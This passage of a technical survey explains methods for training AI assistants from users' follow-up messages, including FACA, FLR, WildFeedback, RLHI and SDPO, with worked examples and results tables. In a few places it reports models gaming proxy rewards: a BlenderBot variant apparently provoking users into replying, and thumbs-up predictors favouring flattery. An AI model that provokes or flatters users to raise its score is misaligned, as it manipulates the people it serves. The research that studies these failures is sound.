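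| Training of the 8B model | Average, nine sets | Average, two Telecom sets |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned reactions, λ = 0.5 | 39.37 | 47.37 |
| Aligned reactions, λ = 0.1 | 36.78 | 45.61 |
| Outcomes only | 34.70 | 30.26 |
| Reactions shifted by one segment | 33.92 | 29.39 |
| Random reactions | 32.66 | 26.32 |
| Reactions with reversed sign | 15.08 | 17.11 |

Shifting the reactions by one segment eliminated the whole gain, although the reactions themselves were the same. This is the most direct evidence here that the next message contains information about the segment just before it. It shows that enough reactions were about that segment to help, but not that all of them were.

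Each row comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. In the main experiment, the three outcome-only runs scored between 34.39 and 34.89 and the three FACA runs between 39.37 and 41.22, so the advantage of aligned reactions is much larger than the variation between runs. The 0.78-point gap between shifted reactions and outcomes only is too small to conclude that misplaced reactions do harm. The shifted model also didn't finish one set of bank tasks, but the other 8B models solved only about 3 percent of those, so the unfinished tasks can hardly explain its lower average.

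### Why Telecom gains the most

Most of the improvement comes from the two Telecom sets. The 14B model's success rate rose from 26.3 to 83.6 percent on one and from 50.6 to 82.7 percent on the other. Those two sets account for about 97 percent of its gain, and its average gain on the other seven was only 0.4 points. For the 8B model, the Telecom sets account for about 64 percent of the gain, and the average gain on the other seven was 2.7 points.

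Zhao and colleagues attribute this to what the user can see. In the Telecom tasks, the agent often has to ask the user to do something on their phone and report the result, so the user's next message often shows directly whether the agent's last instruction worked. In one conversation, the user checks a setting, finds that the phone is on "2G only", and tells the agent. After several changes, a speed test shows 275 megabits per second.

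An agent that changes a flight booking, by contrast, does its work in a database. The customer may happily confirm a change that breaks the airline's rules, just as the tenant may accept a wrong claim about the law.

This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by changing what the user can see within the same task. Part of the Telecom gain may also come from FACA teaching the model to hand control back to the user, which would be useful but doesn't require it to learn much else from reactions. The benchmark ends an attempt after too many errors, and agents make an error when they try to operate the user's phone themselves. On one Telecom set, the FACA-trained 14B model solved 73 tasks that the outcome-only model failed, and the outcome-only model had used up its allowed errors in 68 of them.

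Zhao and colleagues also tested the models on two benchmarks that weren't used in training. On one, which tests whether a phone assistant can anticipate what a user needs, the 8B model went from 9 to 15 successes out of 143 and the 14B model from 15 to 19. On the other, in which an agent and a simulated user work on shared documents, FACA did better on 13 of 16 measures but slightly worse on most of those for travel planning. They evaluated each model once, so this is modest evidence that the benefit carries over to other settings.

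### Measuring the change in a user's mood

FACA compares the reactions to the same segment number in different attempts. This helps when every attempt involves the same difficult user, but it doesn't correct for accumulated annoyance. If the tenant is already angry about two bad drafts, a better third draft may still get −1.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, use the change in the user's state instead. They train models to handle emotional conversations, such as comforting someone or repairing trust after a mistake. After every reply, the simulated user updates two numbers from 0 to 100, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the assistant. The reward for a turn is

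r = ½ × (fall in negative emotion) / 100 + ½ × (improvement in relationship) / 100

If the tenant's negative emotion falls from 80 to 70 after the third draft and the relationship stays the same, that draft gets a small reward of 0.05, even though the tenant is still angry.

Zhu and colleagues then subtract the conversation's average turn reward from each turn's reward, multiply the result by a fixed weight, and add it to the outcome advantage. These adjustments add up to zero over the conversation, so they only move credit from worse turns to better ones. The model therefore can't raise its total credit by collecting small improvements in a conversation that goes badly overall.

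On their test, a score of 0 means the simulated user ended the conversation in the same state as they began it. Qwen3-8B scored −22.4 before training and +22.4 after. Dividing credit among turns made a large difference on this test. Without the turn rewards, training reached only −4.9, and with turn rewards but no subtraction it reached +10.0. When a different model played the user, the trained model scored lower, at +16.6, but still far above the original model's −23.7.

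A real log doesn't contain these numbers, so someone would have to estimate the user's mood from their messages. This is hard when users write little or stay polite while they get annoyed. Before blaming a response for a user's anger, it would at least be worth checking whether the user was already upset.

### Simulated users and real ones

CollabLLM, FACA and EIBench all use simulated users in training, which makes credit assignment easier than with real people. FACA's simulator labels every reaction itself, so nobody has to infer from the wording whether the user is confirming or objecting. The simulator is prompted to push back on wrong proposals and to reveal only what the current step requires. A user who follows these instructions will probably react to mistakes sooner than the tenant did, so it is more accurate to assume that each reaction is about the turn just before it.

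Simulated users can also make the whole task easier. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent based on GPT-5.5 on τ-bench. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with real users, but in 82.4 to 84.4 percent when one of three leading models played the user. Two small general-purpose models lowered its success rate by about 15 points instead. Simulators trained to imitate people came closer to the real rate but were still off by up to 10.3 points. FACA's results may therefore not carry over to real customers.

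Phan and colleagues trained their own simulator partly on conversations in which people reported why they had sent each message and what they thought of the previous response. After each of the agent's responses, the simulator produces a private thought and a message. A language model turns both into coaching notes about how that response could have served the user better, and the agent learns from the notes. This improved the agent with all nine simulators they used for testing. Asking people which response they are reacting to could also help show how often a message is about an older one, which ordinary logs leave unclear.

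To use FACA on real logs, developers would need a language model to infer the labels from users' messages, which Zhao and colleagues suggest but didn't try, and the model would make mistakes. Developers would also have to replace the comparison between attempts, because a real user has each conversation only once. They could compare similar requests from different users, but then some of the difference in reactions would come from the users rather than the responses.

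*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) similarly combines outcomes and reactions, using real logs. Its method, LOFA, trains shopping agents on whether customers bought something and on the instructions they gave during the conversation. LOFA led to better recommendations and more helpful responses than other training methods. However, a purchase is a less reliable outcome than τ-bench's final check, because a customer may leave without buying for reasons unrelated to the agent.

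## Scoring an earlier response from the user's reaction

Once a developer has decided which response a reaction is about, the simplest way to train on the reaction is to turn it into a number, as FACA does with +1, 0 and −1. Some methods base the number only on whether the user replied, while others have a language model interpret the message.

### Whether the user replied, how much and in what mood

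Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested crude signs of a good response on logs from BlenderBot, a social chatbot that Meta opened to the public. The logs contain 3.1 million messages from the bot and as many from people. They labelled each bot message good or bad by one sign at a time, such as whether the user replied at all, whether the reply had at least 20 words, or whether it expressed joy. They used existing classifiers to detect sentiment and joy.

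The bot has to choose its message before it gets a reply, so for each sign, Pang and colleagues trained a small model to predict the label from the conversation so far and the bot's message. BlenderBot, which they didn't retrain, wrote 20 candidate responses each time, and the system picked the one with the highest predicted score.

Crowdworkers then compared the chosen responses with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons the new response won minus the percentage it lost. GPT-3.5 made the judgements for the other three columns and matched the researchers' judgement more than 90 percent of the time.

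| How the system chose the response | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BlenderBot | – | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
| Most probable of the 20 | +3 | 16% | 7% | 43% |
| User likely to reply | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Reply of 5 or more words | +5 | 19% | 9.5% | 56% |
| Reply of 20 or more words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 46% |
| 5 or more words, not negative | +8.5 | 13% | 6% | 60% |
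| 5 or more words, positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% | 41% |
| 5 or more words, joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

Choosing responses that were likely to get any reply didn't improve the bot, and made it more controversial. Pang and colleagues suggest that the bot may have been provoking users into writing again. The bot also had little room to improve on this measure, since the predictor already gave BlenderBot's ordinary responses an average score of 0.957 out of 1.

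Aiming for long user replies produced the biggest lead, and aiming for joy did nearly as well while halving the share of controversial messages. Pang and colleagues caution that a bot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad day. Some of the gain comes from having 20 candidates to choose from. Compared with the most probable candidate, the long-reply (20-word) version led by 7.5 points and the joy version by 4.

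Each percentage comes from about 200 responses, so the rise in unfriendly messages from 9 to 12.5 percent amounts to seven responses and could be chance. The differences in controversial messages are more convincing. The bot aiming for any reply wrote 49, the ordinary bot 34 and the bot aiming for joy 17.

The length of a user's reply is probably a worse sign of response quality for an assistant than for a social chatbot. A tenant who likes the email an assistant drafted to their landlord may write "Thanks", while one who doesn't may write three sentences about what is wrong with it. An assistant trained to get long replies could learn to leave things out.

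### Learning from approval in a picture game

A reaction's wording is a better guide to whether the user was satisfied. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had a model learn from what people wrote after its actions in a game. A person and the model see the same ten tangrams, which are abstract figures that one person might call a bat and another a letter. Only the person knows which three to five are the targets. The person types instructions, the model selects or deselects figures, and the person sees the result with wrong selections marked in red. They win if the model selects exactly the targets before they run out of turns.

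Chen and colleagues used IDEFICS2-8B, an open model that processes images and text. They first trained it on a small set of examples from games between two people, including 90 successful turns, and then ran repeated rounds of play and training. In each round, a version of the model played about 330 games with crowdworkers. The original IDEFICS2-8B then labelled the person's reaction to each action in the logs as positive, negative or, in some versions of the method, neutral.

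A model can do this labelling even if it plays the game badly. It can recognise "no that is a bird, try again" as disapproval without being able to pick out the figure that looks like a rabbit. Chen and colleagues argue that people express approval and disapproval in a fairly limited range of ways, whatever the task.

They compared three ways to train on the labels:

- **Filtered fine-tuning:** the model learns to imitate its own actions that got a positive label, and the rest are discarded.
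- **Policy gradient:** each action gets a reward R of 1 for positive, 0 for neutral or −0.1 for negative, and training raises or lowers its probability accordingly.
- **KTO:** a method that learns from separate good and bad examples, so it doesn't need preference pairs.

In the policy gradient version, the update for an action a in context x is

c × R × ∇ log P(a | x)

where ∇ log P(a | x) is the direction of change that makes the action more probable. For positive and neutral labels, c is 1. For negative labels, c is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the model took it. Without this factor, training could keep pushing down an action that had already become very unlikely, because log P falls without limit as P approaches zero.

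Versions with and without the neutral label made six systems in all, and each went through three rounds. Filtered fine-tuning with two labels did best, so Chen and colleagues ran it for three more rounds. Its share of games won rose from 31 to 82 percent, compared with 100 percent for pairs of people, and the average game shortened from 8.9 to 6.7 turns. The crowdworkers could have become better at giving instructions, so the researchers brought back the starting model in the last round as a control. It won 33 percent of its games, so nearly all the improvement came from training.

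The two systems that learned only from positive labels generally did better than the four that also used negative ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a "no" ruling out one action without showing which of the many others is right. However, the comparison doesn't prove that negative reactions are useless, because the systems also differed in their training methods, and one KTO version became unstable and produced commands like "Deselect select".

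Learning from approved actions worked much better here than in Hancock and colleagues' small-talk experiment, where training a bot on those of its own replies that seemed to please people made it worse. One likely reason is that people in the game can see at once whether the model selected the right figure. More than 90 percent of the positive labels were correct, counting reactions that people judged neutral as correct. A tenant who says thanks for an email with the wrong day in it gets no such visible sign of the mistake, and filtered fine-tuning would teach the model to write that email again.

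### A four-point scale

Two or three labels treat mild and strong reactions alike. In WildReward, Peng and colleagues gave each response a label y from 1 to 4. An outright rejection is 1, a correction is 2, a relevant follow-up that suggests engagement is 3 and clear satisfaction is 4. They left out the remaining neutral messages and trained a reward model to predict the label from the history and the response. Its score is the expected label:

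R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 for an email to a landlord, the email scores 2.6.

The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, chose the better response 69.7 percent of the time on a difficult test designed to mislead reward models with length and style, compared with 62.8 percent for the best of eight conventional reward models. On RewardBench, an older general test, it scored 86 percent, while the best conventional model scored 95.1 percent. Its scores are useful on new responses, but not consistently better than scores from models trained on raters' judgments.

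Peng and colleagues also used the score to train Llama-3.1-8B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. During training, the model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. The model's average on six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when a conventional reward model was used to choose the pairs.

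The scale is sensitive to a few unfair reactions. When Peng and colleagues left out their correction of 572 complaints about justified refusals, a smaller version of the reward model scored the right refusal higher only 28.5 percent of the time, down from 90.4 percent. But the correction also lowered accuracy on harmless prompts, where the model should score an answer above a refusal, from 97 percent to 72 percent.

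### Scoring a reaction that nobody wrote

Real users react to only one version of a response. In *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025) avoid this limit by predicting the reaction. Their method, Follow-up Likelihood as Reward (FLR), computes how probable certain messages would be as the user's next message.

Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 such messages by hand. They cover three qualities: whether the assistant and the user understood each other, whether the response was engaging, and whether it followed instructions. Each quality has ten positive messages, such as "That makes perfect sense!", and ten negative ones, such as "That makes no sense!" A language model M calculates the probability of each message f after a history x and response y. The score for quality t is

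s_t(x, y) = average of log P_M(f | x, y) over the positive messages − the same average over the negative messages

The final score is the average of the scores for the three qualities. The model doesn't have to generate any text, because it can calculate the probability of a given message one token at a time.

Suppose a tenant asks for a short email saying that the heater broke on Monday. Response A is short and correct, and response B is long and says Sunday. To keep the sums simple, the table uses one quality, one message of each kind and invented probabilities. Real probabilities would be much smaller.

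| Response | "That's exactly what I asked for." | "You didn't follow my instructions." | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.001 | log 0.004 − log 0.001 = 1.39 |
| B | 0.006 | 0.012 | log 0.006 − log 0.012 = −0.69 |

FLR scores A 2.08 higher than B. The positive message alone would have given B the higher score, because both kinds of comment are more likely after B. Subtracting the negative message's score corrects for this.

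The correction matters in practice. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as M, FLR scored the preferred response higher in 66.4 percent of comparisons, averaged over eight benchmarks where guessing would get 50 percent. Using only the positive messages gave 54.7 percent, and using only the negative ones gave 57.5 percent. The table compares FLR with other scoring methods, and its last column shows the average correlation with quality ratings on four further benchmarks.

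| Method | Accuracy on pairs | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the response itself | 56.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge | 65.7% | 0.13 |
| FLR | 66.4% | 0.43 |
| FLR, after training on written feedback | 71.0% | 0.58 |
| ArmoRM, a conventional reward model | 76.3% | 0.50 |

All the FLR rows use Llama. For the trained version, Zhang and colleagues took 100,000 pieces of written feedback from an existing dataset, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them in the first person, and trained M to produce the rewritten feedback. Their claim that FLR matches strong reward models is fair for the trained version on ratings, but on pairs even that version is about five points behind ArmoRM, which was trained on around a million annotated comparisons.

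The method may also not need all 60 messages. "What are you trying to say?" alone scored 66.6 percent on pairs, slightly more than the full set, although its correlation with ratings was weaker. Zhang and colleagues found this message by testing the candidates on the same benchmarks, so some of its success may be luck.

For training, the policy wrote several responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a preference pair. DPO training on these pairs raised Llama's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 28.7 to 33.2 percent when the original Llama supplied the FLR scores, and to 34.2 percent with the trained version of FLR. For another open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, untrained FLR lowered the rate from 29.7 to 28.8 percent, while the trained version raised it to 34.3 percent. In a separate comparison on different prompts, the same Llama policy reached 41.4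 percent with ArmoRM's scores and 35.2 percent with those from trained FLR.

### What a predicted reaction can replace

A model can predict a reaction to any response, including one no user has seen, so predicted reactions can be used to rank several answers to the same request. They can even be more useful than real reactions for finding mistakes that are visible in the conversation. For example, a model that compares the email with the request may predict a complaint about Sunday, even though the actual tenant said thanks.

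FLR calculates its score from the history, the response and what M learned in training. If two tenants send the same request and get the same email, M predicts the same reaction from both, even if one wants it shorter and the other wants more detail. FLR also has no information about what happens after the response, such as whether the landlord ignored the email or a program crashed on the user's computer. If M fails to detect that an answer is false, it may well predict that the user will be pleased.

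Models also don't react quite as people do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users. The simulators were too cooperative, showed too little frustration and gave uniformly more positive feedback. More capable models weren't necessarily more realistic users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes models trained to follow instructions, the kind FLR uses, as poor stand-ins for people.

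This is less of a problem for FLR than for a simulator that has to hold a conversation. If M overestimates the likelihood of praise after every response, the excess cancels out when FLR compares two responses. But if M underestimates the likelihood of frustration where real people would feel it, that error doesn't cancel out. The hand-written messages are also unlike most real reactions. Users often just rephrase their request, but none of the 60 messages does that.

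### How Meta used continuing and thumbs-up

Developers with a large product can learn to predict what their own users do. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The characters were meant for entertaining social chat, and Meta measured success by how many people used them and how much.

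The team trained models to predict five user signals from the conversation and the latest response:

- continuing the conversation within ten minutes
- a "love" reaction
- a thumbs-up
- a thumbs-down
- written feedback on the response

Nie and colleagues kept only the predicted chances that the user would continue and would give a thumbs-up, because these performed consistently. In a small study, both agreed closely with the team's main reward model, which had learned from annotators' comparisons, and both tended to rise across successive versions. This agreement is reassuring, but it also means that the two signals may add little beyond what the annotators already provided.

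Nie and colleagues used the predictions to help select training data. For each of a set of logged prompts, candidate models wrote several responses, reward scores ranked them, and the best one became a training example if it scored high enough. The two user signals were additional scores in this ranking. The team decided against using them as rewards in reinforcement learning because of four biases:

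- Users often give no thumbs-up to a clarifying question and save it for the final answer. The thumbs-up model therefore preferred long answers to questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the model learned to favour flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative labels differs between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict the label from the kind of conversation without assessing the response.
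- The models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier.

The first two are failures of credit assignment, because the thumbs-up rewards the last response for help that came earlier. The last two should do less harm when the scores are used only to rank responses to the same history, because the kind of conversation and the user's earlier mood are the same for every candidate.

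Selecting data also limits how far a model can exploit a faulty score, because the selection can only draw on responses that existing models wrote. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, keeps changing the policy towards whatever scores well. The team had seen the danger with version 12. On user conversations, the main reward model scored it higher than its predecessor in 70.7 percent of cases, but people's use of the product hardly grew in breadth and fell 2.9 percent in depth. Nie and colleagues leave open how to use user signals safely in reinforcement learning.

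Seven of the eight versions released after the launch increased use of the product, by up to 8.8 percent in breadth and 19.4 percent in depth. These gains came from the whole process, including annotators' preferences and new image features, so they don't show how much the two user signals contributed.

### When the user does nothing

A missing thumbs-up is hard to score because satisfied users often don't give one. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, analyse this problem using the example of copying a response. Let q be the chance that the user likes a response, and t the chance that a user acts on their opinion by copying responses they like. If the user doesn't copy the response, the chance that they liked it anyway is

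q(1 − t) / (1 − qt)

Suppose users like 70 percent of responses and copy only responses they like. If they copy 80 percent of the factual answers they like, an uncopied factual answer has a 32 percent chance of being one they liked. If they copy only 5 percent of the casual chat they like, the chance for an uncopied chat response is 69 percent. A developer who counted every uncopied response as bad would be wrong about most of the chat, and would teach the model that factual answers are better than casual chat.

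Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate q and another to estimate t, then use both estimates to decide how much an uncopied response should count as bad. It is hard to separate q from t because the log shows only how often users copy, which is q × t. Users who like 70 percent of responses and copy a tenth of those have the same copying rate as users who like 10 percent and copy 70 percent of those. Their proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimates of q and t are correct. The method worked in their experiments, but they simulated users' actions from existing ratings, so it still needs a test on real users.

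### Opposite complaints with the same score

Even a perfectly measured score can hide what the user wanted. Suppose an assistant writes the same medium-length email to a landlord for two tenants. One rejects it because it is too long and the other because it leaves out the history of the problem, but both reactions get a score of −1.

If the policy gives the medium email a probability of 60 percent and a shorter and a longer one 20 percent each, a negative reward lowers the medium email's probability and, in the simplest case, raises the other two equally. The update is the same for both tenants, although they asked for opposite changes.

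Averaging the scores in FLR similarly hides differences, because a dull email that follows the instructions can get the same average as a lively one that ignores them.

A model can learn from scores alone which length most tenants prefer, but it needs many rounds of trial and error to learn what the first tenant had already said. Chen and colleagues list the single number as a limitation of their method and suggest extracting an explanation in words instead. Other methods train on the content of the feedback because "too long" shows, after one message, that the email should be shorter.

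## Using the follow-up message to correct the earlier response

When a tenant replies "too long" to an email the assistant drafted, the assistant has most of what it needs to write a better one. A developer can add that reply to the original request, ask the model again, and expect a shorter email. The developer can then train the model to write something like the second email when given only the original request.

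Using a follow-up message to correct the earlier response only works if the model understands the message and can act on it. The correction also has to suit other people who send the same original request. If a user asks for a recipe and then says they wanted a vegan one, for example, the corrected response often won't suit the next person who asks.

### WildFeedback: writing the answer the user wanted

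The most direct approach is to write out the better response and train on the pair. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, did this with the 148,715 multi-turn conversations in WildChat:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, checks every user message against nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision, a factual correction or a complaint about style. It found 27,711 dissatisfied messages.
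2. GPT-4o summarises what the feedback shows about the user's preferences, for example that they want a short email.
3. It answers the request again with this summary among its instructions, along with a reminder that the response should be safe.
4. The new answer becomes the preferred response in a preference pair, and the answer that drew the complaint becomes the rejected one.

This produced 20,281 pairs. Shi and colleagues also made versions in which a small open model wrote both responses, one with the summary and one without. The small models were worse at using the summary. In a sample of 500 pairs, GPT-4o's new answer suited the user better than the rejected one more than 70 percent of the time, compared with only about half the time for the small models. Shi and colleagues therefore removed the small-model pairs in which the new answer did not suit the user better, which left between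 9,194 and 11,509 pairs for each model.

Four annotators checked the first step on 50 conversations. GPT-4o agreed with them almost as much as they agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69 versus 0.70 for satisfaction and 0.50 versus 0.54 for dissatisfaction. When GPT-4o flagged a message as dissatisfied, it was right 83 percent of the time, but it found only 48 percent of the dissatisfied messages. This is a reasonable tradeoff for training data, because missing a complaint only means one fewer example, whereas a false complaint trains the model to do the wrong thing.

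Half of the cases of dissatisfaction that annotators labelled were requests for revision, which often follow good responses. This is less of a problem here than in a method that simply penalises the response, because a pair of answers only trains the policy to prefer the new one to the old one.

Shi and colleagues trained three open models to imitate the preferred responses, then trained them with DPO on the pairs. For comparison, they trained the same models on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset that takes its prompts from instruction collections and its preferences from GPT-4 instead of users. They generated new responses for it in the same two ways. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

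| Model | Writer of the preferred responses | Before training | UltraFeedback | WildFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | Phi 3 | 24.3 | 27.2 | 29.0 |
| Phi 3 | GPT-4o | 24.3 | 32.5 | 34.9 |
| LLaMA 3 | LLaMA 3 | 22.9 | 28.8 | 30.1 |
| LLaMA 3 | GPT-4o | 22.9 | 32.2 | 34.2 |
| Qwen 2 | Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 38.3 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2 | GPT-4o | 28.7 | 40.6 | 39.4 |

WildFeedback did better than UltraFeedback in five of the six comparisons. On average, WildFeedback raised the win rate by 9.7 points and UltraFeedback raised it by 8.0 without any user feedback, so real conversations account for only about two points of the gain. Some of that may come from WildChat's requests rather than from the complaints.

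### A judge that knows what the user asked for

AlpacaEval's judge has no information about what a particular user wanted. Shi and colleagues therefore built a test from 540 WildChat requests by users who weren't in the training data, and gave the judge a checklist of each user's preferences, drawn from that user's feedback. For the landlord's tenant, the checklist might require the email to be short and to say Monday.

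WildFeedback compared LLaMA 3 trained on its dataset with LLaMA 3 trained on UltraFeedback. Without the checklist, the judge preferred the WildFeedback version 45.5 percent of the time and the UltraFeedback version 38.8 percent, and the rest were ties. With the checklist, the judge preferred the WildFeedback version 50.8 percent of the time.

So the training did teach the model something about what dissatisfied users tend to want. It is harder to tell how much, because GPT-4o summarised the preferences, wrote the training answers and acted as the judge. If it misread a common kind of complaint, the same mistake would affect both the training data and the test. Its checklist verdicts matched people's 57 percent of the time, while people matched each other 63 percent of the time. Shi and colleagues also chose requests whose preferences were typical of similar requests, so the test provides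 little evidence about users with unusual tastes.

When GPT-4o compared the pairs without a checklist, it often chose the answer written without the user's preferences. A judge that hasn't seen the follow-up message may mark a response down for making the change the user requested.

### Rewrites guided by the user

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a 2025 paper from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues had the model being trained rewrite its own responses. Their approach, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), has two forms.

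The first method uses follow-up messages directly. GPT-4o classified 26.5 percent of all user messages in WildChat, including opening requests, as new attempts at the same task with feedback. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then used each of these messages to revise the earlier response. Its prompt said not to make the response much longer unless the user wanted that, not to mention the feedback, and to stay within safety guidelines whatever the user suggested. The rewrite and the original formed a preference pair.

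The sorting was rough, because GPT-4o saw the user's two requests but not the response between them. One user asked what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, and then how that world's social classes see it. Jin and colleagues count the second question as a new attempt with feedback, but the user may well have been happy with the first answer and curious to know more. Rewriting the first answer to address the second question would teach the model to discuss social classes without being asked.

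RLHI also gives the policy a persona, which is a list of up to five points about how this user likes the assistant to respond, drawn from their messages across conversations. With persona p, preferred rewrite y⁺ and original response y⁻, training maximises log σ(z), where

z = β × [ log( π(y⁺ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁺ | x, p) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x, p) / π_ref(y⁻ | x, p) ) ]

π is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model before training, and β controls how sharply the training separates the two responses. This is ordinary DPO with p added. It makes the rewrite more probable relative to the original, with both measured against the starting model. The persona should also stop some corrections from spreading too far. If it says that this tenant likes short emails, the policy can learn to write short emails for such people instead of for everyone.

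The second form of RLHI is for requests that got no feedback. The model writes 64 responses, a reward model scores them using the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a pair. The user's earlier messages influence the result only through the persona.

Jin and colleagues didn't want to train Llama on ChatGPT's writing, so they kept the users' messages and had Llama write new assistant responses. The users' complaints are therefore about responses that are no longer in the data. For example, if Llama's version of the landlord email already says Monday, the user's correction, "It broke on Monday, not Sunday", leaves Llama nothing to fix. They removed rewrites that the reward model scored below the original, which should catch some of these mismatches.

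### What the user's feedback added

In their main test, Jin and colleagues compared each model's responses with ChatGPT's original ones, using the last five conversations from each of 100 WildChat users. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 judged each pair, using a summary of the user's preferences to predict which response that user would choose. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won overall and on personalisation alone, along with its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 score.

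| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Overall | Personalisation | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 38.2 | 20.9 |
| New responses written without the user's feedback | 46.3 | 52.5 | 34.7 |
| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 52.0 | 54.6 | 35.2 |
| Reward model without the persona | 47.9 | 52.7 | 77.0 |
| Reward model with the persona | 51.3 | 61.0 | 77.9 |

The second row is a control in which the model wrote each response again without seeing its first attempt or the user's feedback. Training on these new responses produced most of the improvement. The feedback added 5.7 points overall but only 0.5 on AlpacaEval, and other experiments also suggest that feedback can add little.

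The results were more encouraging on the first message of a conversation than overall. On first messages, the model trained with feedback won 57.0 percent of comparisons and the control won 47.2 percent. On later messages, the gap was only 4 points. Before the first response, the user has had no chance to complain in that conversation, so the larger gap suggests that the model learned to anticipate what users would otherwise have had to ask for.

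When the test prompt also included the persona, the model trained on guided rewrites had a win rate of 62.5 percent on personalisation and 54.9 percent overall. But it followed instructions slightly less well, so including a user's habits can make a model's response fit the current request less closely.

Most of the benefit depended on the filtering. Without it, guided rewrites gained only 2.5 points on the user-based test and 3.3 on the standard ones. Jin and colleagues attribute these small gains to poor prompts, harmful feedback, and feedback that contradicts the user's earlier requests. A developer who uses this method therefore relies on the reward model's scores as well as the user's feedback.

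Training on 1,268 users also worked better than training on a similar amount of data from ten users. In a separate study, ten people each compared responses on 50 turns. They preferred the model trained with guided rewrites to the original Llama 72.6 percent of the time, and the model trained with persona-based rewards 74.0 percent of the time. That supports the o3 judge's verdict on the training as a whole, but these people weren't the original users, and the figures don't show what the feedback contributed.

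Jin and colleagues used simulated users for maths because they had no public log of people correcting a model's reasoning. They took 10,000 wrong solutions in which human annotators had already marked the faulty steps, and turned the marks into messages such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Training on the solutions rewritten in response to these messages raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. This suggests a model can learn from a short message that points to a mistake, although real users would sometimes point to a step that was right.

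### The hindsight model

Writing a new response takes computation, and someone then has to check that it is better. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid both steps with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which keeps the original response and identifies the parts the model would have been less likely to write if its prompt had included the user's follow-up message. Distillation means training one model, the student, to match the probabilities of another, the teacher. In SDPO, the student and the teacher are the same model, but only the teacher's prompt includes the follow-up.

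The teacher is the hindsight model. Its prompt contains the history x and the follow-up message o, which it introduces as a future message from the user, with the instruction "Use this to guide your answer to the user prompt". The hindsight model doesn't write anything. It goes through the original response and gives the probability of each token, given the tokens before it. The policy does the same without o, and the two probabilities for token y_i give its advantage:

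A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

y_<i stands for the tokens before y_i. A positive A_i means that the follow-up message makes the token look better, and a negative one means that it makes the token look worse.

This ratio comes from trying to make the policy match the hindsight model at every position. The distance between them at position i is

KL( π(· | x, y_<i) ‖ π(· | x, o, y_<i) ) = E[ log π(y_i | x, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) ] = −E[ A_i ]

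where the average is over the tokens the policy might write next. To reduce the distance, training holds the hindsight model fixed and follows the gradient with respect to the policy's weights:

gradient of the distance = −E[ A_i × ∇ log π(y_i | x, y_<i) ]

Differentiating the log π inside the average adds only the average of ∇ log π, which is always zero. So a step that brings the policy closer to the hindsight model raises the probability of tokens with a positive A_i and lowers it for tokens with a negative A_i. This is the policy gradient update from the tangram game, with a separate reward for each token. One sampled token per position gives the right gradient on average, so the method doesn't have to compare the two models on every token in the vocabulary.

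### "I said YES or NO only"

In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks whether water is wet and wants the answer YES or NO. The assistant writes "YES, water is wet", and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Token in the response | Policy | Hindsight model | A_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.77 | +0.10 |
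| the comma | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.30 |
| water | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.51 |

A single score of −1 would have penalised "YES" as much as everything after it. Here the correct answer gets a slight boost, and most of the penalty goes to the comma, where the response should have ended. Making the comma less likely makes stopping after "YES" more likely. "Water" gets a smaller penalty than the comma because the hindsight model scores it as the continuation of a sentence that has already started.

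Scoring tokens separately also reduces the harm when a user is reacting to an older response. After the complaint about Monday, the hindsight model might make some words in the text to the neighbour a little less likely, but that text contains no "Sunday" to penalise. The two emails that contained the mistake still go unpenalised.

### The link to the user's hidden reward

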